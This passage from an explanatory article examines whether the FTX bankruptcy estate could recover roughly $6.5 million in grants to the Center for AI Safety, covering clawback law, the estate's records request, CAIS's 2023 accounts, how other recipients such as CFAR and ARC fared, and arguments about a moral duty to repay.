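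The estate can win by showing that the company paid with intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. It can also win, whatever the company's motives, by showing that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent when it paid, became insolvent by paying, or met one of a few similar tests of financial weakness.

A donation easily meets the test of value, because a company's creditors gain nothing from a summer course or a competition. CAIS also reported no revenue from services in 2022, according to Intellispect. CAIS could have argued that the Future Fund wanted its projects, but they benefited students and researchers, not FTX.

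Insolvency is harder to prove because it depends on the date. Under the Code, a company is insolvent when its debts exceed the fair value of its property. *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK* (Knauth, 2024) reports that when the FTX.com exchange filed for bankruptcy, it held only 0.1% of the bitcoin that customers believed they had deposited. That figure covers one asset in November 2022, so it does not prove that any particular FTX company was insolvent in May. The estate could instead have argued intent to defraud, which requires no proof of insolvency. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, but the estate would still have had to connect the fraud to these gifts.

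There is no evidence that CAIS knew of the fraud in 2022, but under section 548 even a recipient who acted in good faith can keep money only to the extent that it gave value in return. Spending the money on charitable work is no defence either, because section 550 allows a court to order repayment of its value. Congress gave charities some extra protection in 1998, but it covers only donations from individuals and does not apply if the donor intended to defraud creditors.

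People CAIS paid are in a stronger position. Under section 550, later recipients can keep money if they gave value for it in good faith, without knowing that the estate could undo the original payment. CAIS's employees worked for their salaries, and winners of the Trojan Detection Challenge had to hand over their code and methods. Students on the summer course might have found it harder to show their coursework counted as value. Anyone who received FTX money after the collapse might have struggled to show they didn't know of a problem, although Open Philanthropy seems to have paid for many of the later prizes.

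Most of these sums were probably too small to pursue. According to a commenter on *Habryka's quick takes*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, FTX's lawyers told the court in a related case that suing many of the smaller recipients further down the chain would be uneconomical.

Section 546 gave the estate two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, so the deadline passed in November 2024. The estate could also use state laws that cover transfers made more than two years before the filing, but the same deadline applied. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the same forum, explains that demand letters and negotiations do not extend the deadline. A recipient can give the estate more time by signing what is called a tolling agreement. Unless CAIS signed one, the estate can no longer bring a new claim against it under these rules.

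### Which FTX company paid

Section 548 covers only the property of a bankrupt company, and the FTX Foundation was not bankrupt. When FTX sought records from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, CFAR argued that its donations had come from FTX's charitable trust, which was outside the bankruptcy, according to Law360 (2023). CAIS could have made the same argument if the foundation had paid its grants.

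It is unclear which account the money came from. FTX's lawyers called the $6.5 million "debtors' funds", meaning money that belonged to the bankrupt companies. One of those companies, such as Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda Research, may have paid CAIS directly. In that case, CAIS would have had to show that it gave that company something of value.

Alternatively, a bankrupt company may have given the money to the foundation, which passed it on to CAIS. As a later recipient, CAIS might have pointed to work it had promised the foundation in return. That argument would be somewhat stronger, but still difficult to make for a gift. The estate could have replied that the foundation only forwarded the money and never controlled it.

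The estate later sued CFAR. Five FTX companies brought the case and named the foundation as a defendant alongside CFAR, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).

### The request for CAIS's records

On 25 October 2023, FTX asked the Delaware bankruptcy court to let it obtain documents and information from CAIS. It made the request under Rule 2004, which lets an estate investigate a bankrupt company's affairs before deciding whether to sue anyone. Its lawyers wanted accounting records and details of payments, agreements and contracts. Those documents would probably show details missing from the Future Fund's public lists, including what the $6.5 million was for, what conditions came with it and which company sent it.

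FTX's lawyers told the court that CAIS had refused to account for the transfers voluntarily. According to the filing, which PYMNTS quoted, the two sides spoke by phone on 22 August and exchanged emails between 2 and 6 October without reaching agreement. The lawyers said they then sent a formal request on 10 October to arrange further talks, and CAIS did not reply. PYMNTS asked CAIS for comment but had not received any by publication.

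This is FTX's account, and CAIS may have had ordinary reasons for its silence. Lightcone, the CFAR project that runs the LessWrong forum, ignored some of the estate's messages in 2023. The lawyers it consulted had advised it to wait, partly because the estate could use anything Lightcone said against it. CAIS may have received similar advice.

FTX sought CFAR's records two days before it filed the CAIS motion (Keely, 2023, *FTX Seeks Records From Effective Altruism-Tied Org In Ch. 11*), so the motion seems to have been part of a wider effort to trace donations. Marquez wrote that FTX had already subpoenaed CAIS, but Bloomberg Law reported that it was still seeking a subpoena, which fits a request awaiting a judge's decision.

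### Whether CAIS returned any money

There is no known report of a decision on the motion, a lawsuit against CAIS, a settlement or a repayment. However, CAIS and the estate could have settled with almost no publicity.

In August 2023 FTX asked the court for a faster way to settle its smaller claims. It first proposed a limit of $10 million per settlement. After the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, objected, FTX lowered the limit to $7 million and offered to file monthly reports of the settlements it had signed, according to Finance Magnates. The judge would not have to approve each settlement, according to CryptoSlate. On 23 August, a day after FTX's call with CAIS, the judge approved a version of the procedure for claims under $15 million (Sullivan 2023, *FTX Gets Approval To Fast-Track Claims Under $15M*).

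A $6.5 million claim would fall under that limit, so a settlement with CAIS might appear only as a line in a monthly report on the docket. The docket had passed 36,000 entries by September 2026, according to ElevenFlo (2026).

A lawsuit would have been more visible, because it would have had its own case number and public complaint. If the estate did not sue before the deadline, it settled with CAIS, obtained more time or let the claim lapse.

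CAIS's accounts for 2023 contain a large gap that could be a repayment. A nonprofit's net assets are what it owns minus what it owes. They normally change over a year by the difference between its revenue and its expenses, but CAIS's ended 2023 far lower than that calculation implies:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the end of 2022 | $5,843,300 |
| Plus revenue in 2023 | $16,089,191 |
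| Minus expenses in 2023 | $8,134,449 |
| Expected net assets at the end of 2023 | $13,798,042 |
| Reported net assets at the end of 2023 | $8,538,240 |
| Difference | $5,259,802 |

Nonprofits reconcile such differences in Part XI of Form 990, which has separate lines for items such as investment gains and losses, corrections to earlier years, and other changes. They explain the other changes in Schedule O. The totals above do not show which of these applied, but investment losses are an unlikely cause because CAIS held cash and no investments at the end of 2022.

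CAIS could have repaid FTX and recorded the payment as a reversal of the 2022 gifts instead of as an expense. But FTX's lawyers described the two sides as deadlocked in late October 2023, so CAIS could have paid that year only if the two sides reached an agreement within about two months. The gap is also about $1.2 million smaller than the lawyers' minimum figure, although a settlement for part of the money would explain that. Alternatively, CAIS might have recorded a debt to FTX without paying it, which would have lowered its net assets in the same way. A large new liability on its 2023 balance sheet would support that explanation.

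An accounting correction could also explain the gap, which is only $99,802 larger than Open Philanthropy's $5.16 million award of November 2022. Grantable lists that award under 2023, and grants awarded in one year and paid in the next are a common source of accounting errors.

Recording the grant a year late would not explain the gap, because adding a missing grant to the 2022 accounts would raise CAIS's net assets, and this adjustment lowered them. For a correction to explain the gap, CAIS would have to have counted the grant in both 2022 and 2023 and then removed one copy. That conflicts with the evidence that almost all of its 2022 income came from FTX, so the similar amounts may be a coincidence. These figures alone are not good evidence of either a repayment or a correction.

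### How other recipients fared

By May 2024, the FTX estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them. The *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), an independent review for the bankruptcy court, describes how FTX's lawyers worked through a list of over 1,200 charitable donations, starting with the largest. They concluded that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth.

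Effective Ventures, a pair of US and British charities that housed several effective altruism projects, paid $26.8 million of this, assuming the examiner's total includes its settlements. The other recipients would then have paid less than $900,000 each on average. A $6.5 million claim would have been among the larger ones, so the estate had good reason to pursue CAIS.

Effective Ventures repaid the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. It kept smaller sums from 2018 and 2019, which were outside the two-year period. Its US arm's share of the repayment was more than $22.5 million, which was too large for the fast procedure, so FTX had to ask the judge to approve the deal publicly.

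The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research nonprofit, had received a $1.25 million grant. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would set the full amount aside for FTX's customers or creditors. In 2024, it reported that it had returned the money, minus legal and administrative expenses.

CFAR resisted, and FTX sued it on 13 May 2024, less than seven months after asking for its records. FTX sought about $5 million, including a $1 million deposit it had paid for a property purchase. Lightcone said it had spent almost all of its grants, about $4 million, by the time FTX collapsed. It had offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, and the estate had refused. According to PacerMonitor, the two sides had agreed by early July to give CFAR more time to respond. PacerMonitor's record of the case ends there and shows no ruling or settlement.

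The CFAR case makes it less likely that the estate forgot about CAIS. The estate was willing to sue CFAR over a smaller sum, even though CFAR had already spent most of it. CAIS had $8.5 million in net assets at the end of 2023 and would have been better able to pay. No suit against CAIS has been reported, perhaps because the two sides settled quietly or agreed to extend the deadline, or because the estate decided that the claim was not worth pursuing.

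In July 2025, FTX agreed to drop lawsuits against six political organisations over donations of roughly $28.75 million, according to *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025). It is unclear whether the organisations paid anything in return.

### Whether recipients should return the money

A recipient might have a moral duty to return money that the estate cannot or does not reclaim. ARC thought that its grant morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. But it called its decision "particularly straightforward" because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters who could replace the funding. It considered the question harder for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started.

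By those criteria, CAIS was closer to ARC than to Lightcone, because it had plenty of unspent money and a new major funder. It would have found it harder to return the money it had spent on salaries and the summer course.

In *FTX, golden geese, and the widow's mite*, Elizabeth, a freelance researcher who received $33,000 from FTX, argued that recipients should give up unspent money but keep what they had earned. In her view, prosperity depends on people trusting one another, and theft damages that trust even when the thief has good intentions. Bankman-Fried apparently stole partly to fund good causes, so spending the remaining money on those causes would give him what he wanted. She thought people should not have to return money that was already gone, because they had done real work for it. She included costs they had taken on because they expected the grant, such as moving to another country.

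Elizabeth still had about a fifth of her grant. After the estate failed to answer her emails for months, she planned to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity, because FTX had shown little interest in American poverty.

A commenter replied that it should be harder for charities than for individuals to avoid repaying money they have already spent. A researcher who repays her wages has worked for nothing, whereas a cancer charity that receives stolen money and spends it on cancer research has advanced its own purpose, so repaying the money leaves it roughly where it would have been without the gift. On this view, CAIS's students and employees could keep what it paid them, but CAIS could still owe the full amount.

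A charity that has already spent a grant has to repay it with other donors' money. Lightcone asked Open Philanthropy for money to settle with FTX, and Open Philanthropy declined. Donors who give to AI safety may reasonably object to compensating a failed exchange's customers, but a charity that keeps stolen money is funding its work at those customers' expense.

FTX's plan to repay its customers in full weakens the case for returning money. In early 2024, when the estate first expected to be able to repay them in full, the bankruptcy lawyer Eric Monzo said that clawbacks "may go away", as quoted by Longterm Wiki. FTX still sued CFAR a few months later. The court approved the repayment plan in October 2024. The plan took effect on 3 January 2025, when the FTX Recovery Trust took over the estate, according to the trust's 2025 court filing.

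The first $1.2 billion went to customers with claims under $50,000 in February 2025 (McGrath, 2025). The trust paid out about $2.2 billion more in March 2026 and $900 million in July, according to AskFuzz's *FTX bankruptcy one final KYC dispute remains*. If customers receive the full value of their claims anyway, money recovered from a charity is more likely to go towards interest or lower-ranking claims than towards missing deposits.

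But "in full" means the dollar value of customers' holdings when FTX failed. Someone who had one bitcoin on the exchange receives its November 2022 price plus interest. One of FTX's financial advisers testified that buying enough cryptocurrency to repay customers in kind would be extremely expensive, according to Knauth. Elizabeth pointed out that bitcoin had since risen about sixfold, so even a 120% repayment left its owners with much less than their bitcoin would have been worth. ARC had said that it might reconsider returning its grant if customers unexpectedly got all their money back, but it returned the grant in 2024, the year the estate announced that it expected to repay customers in full.
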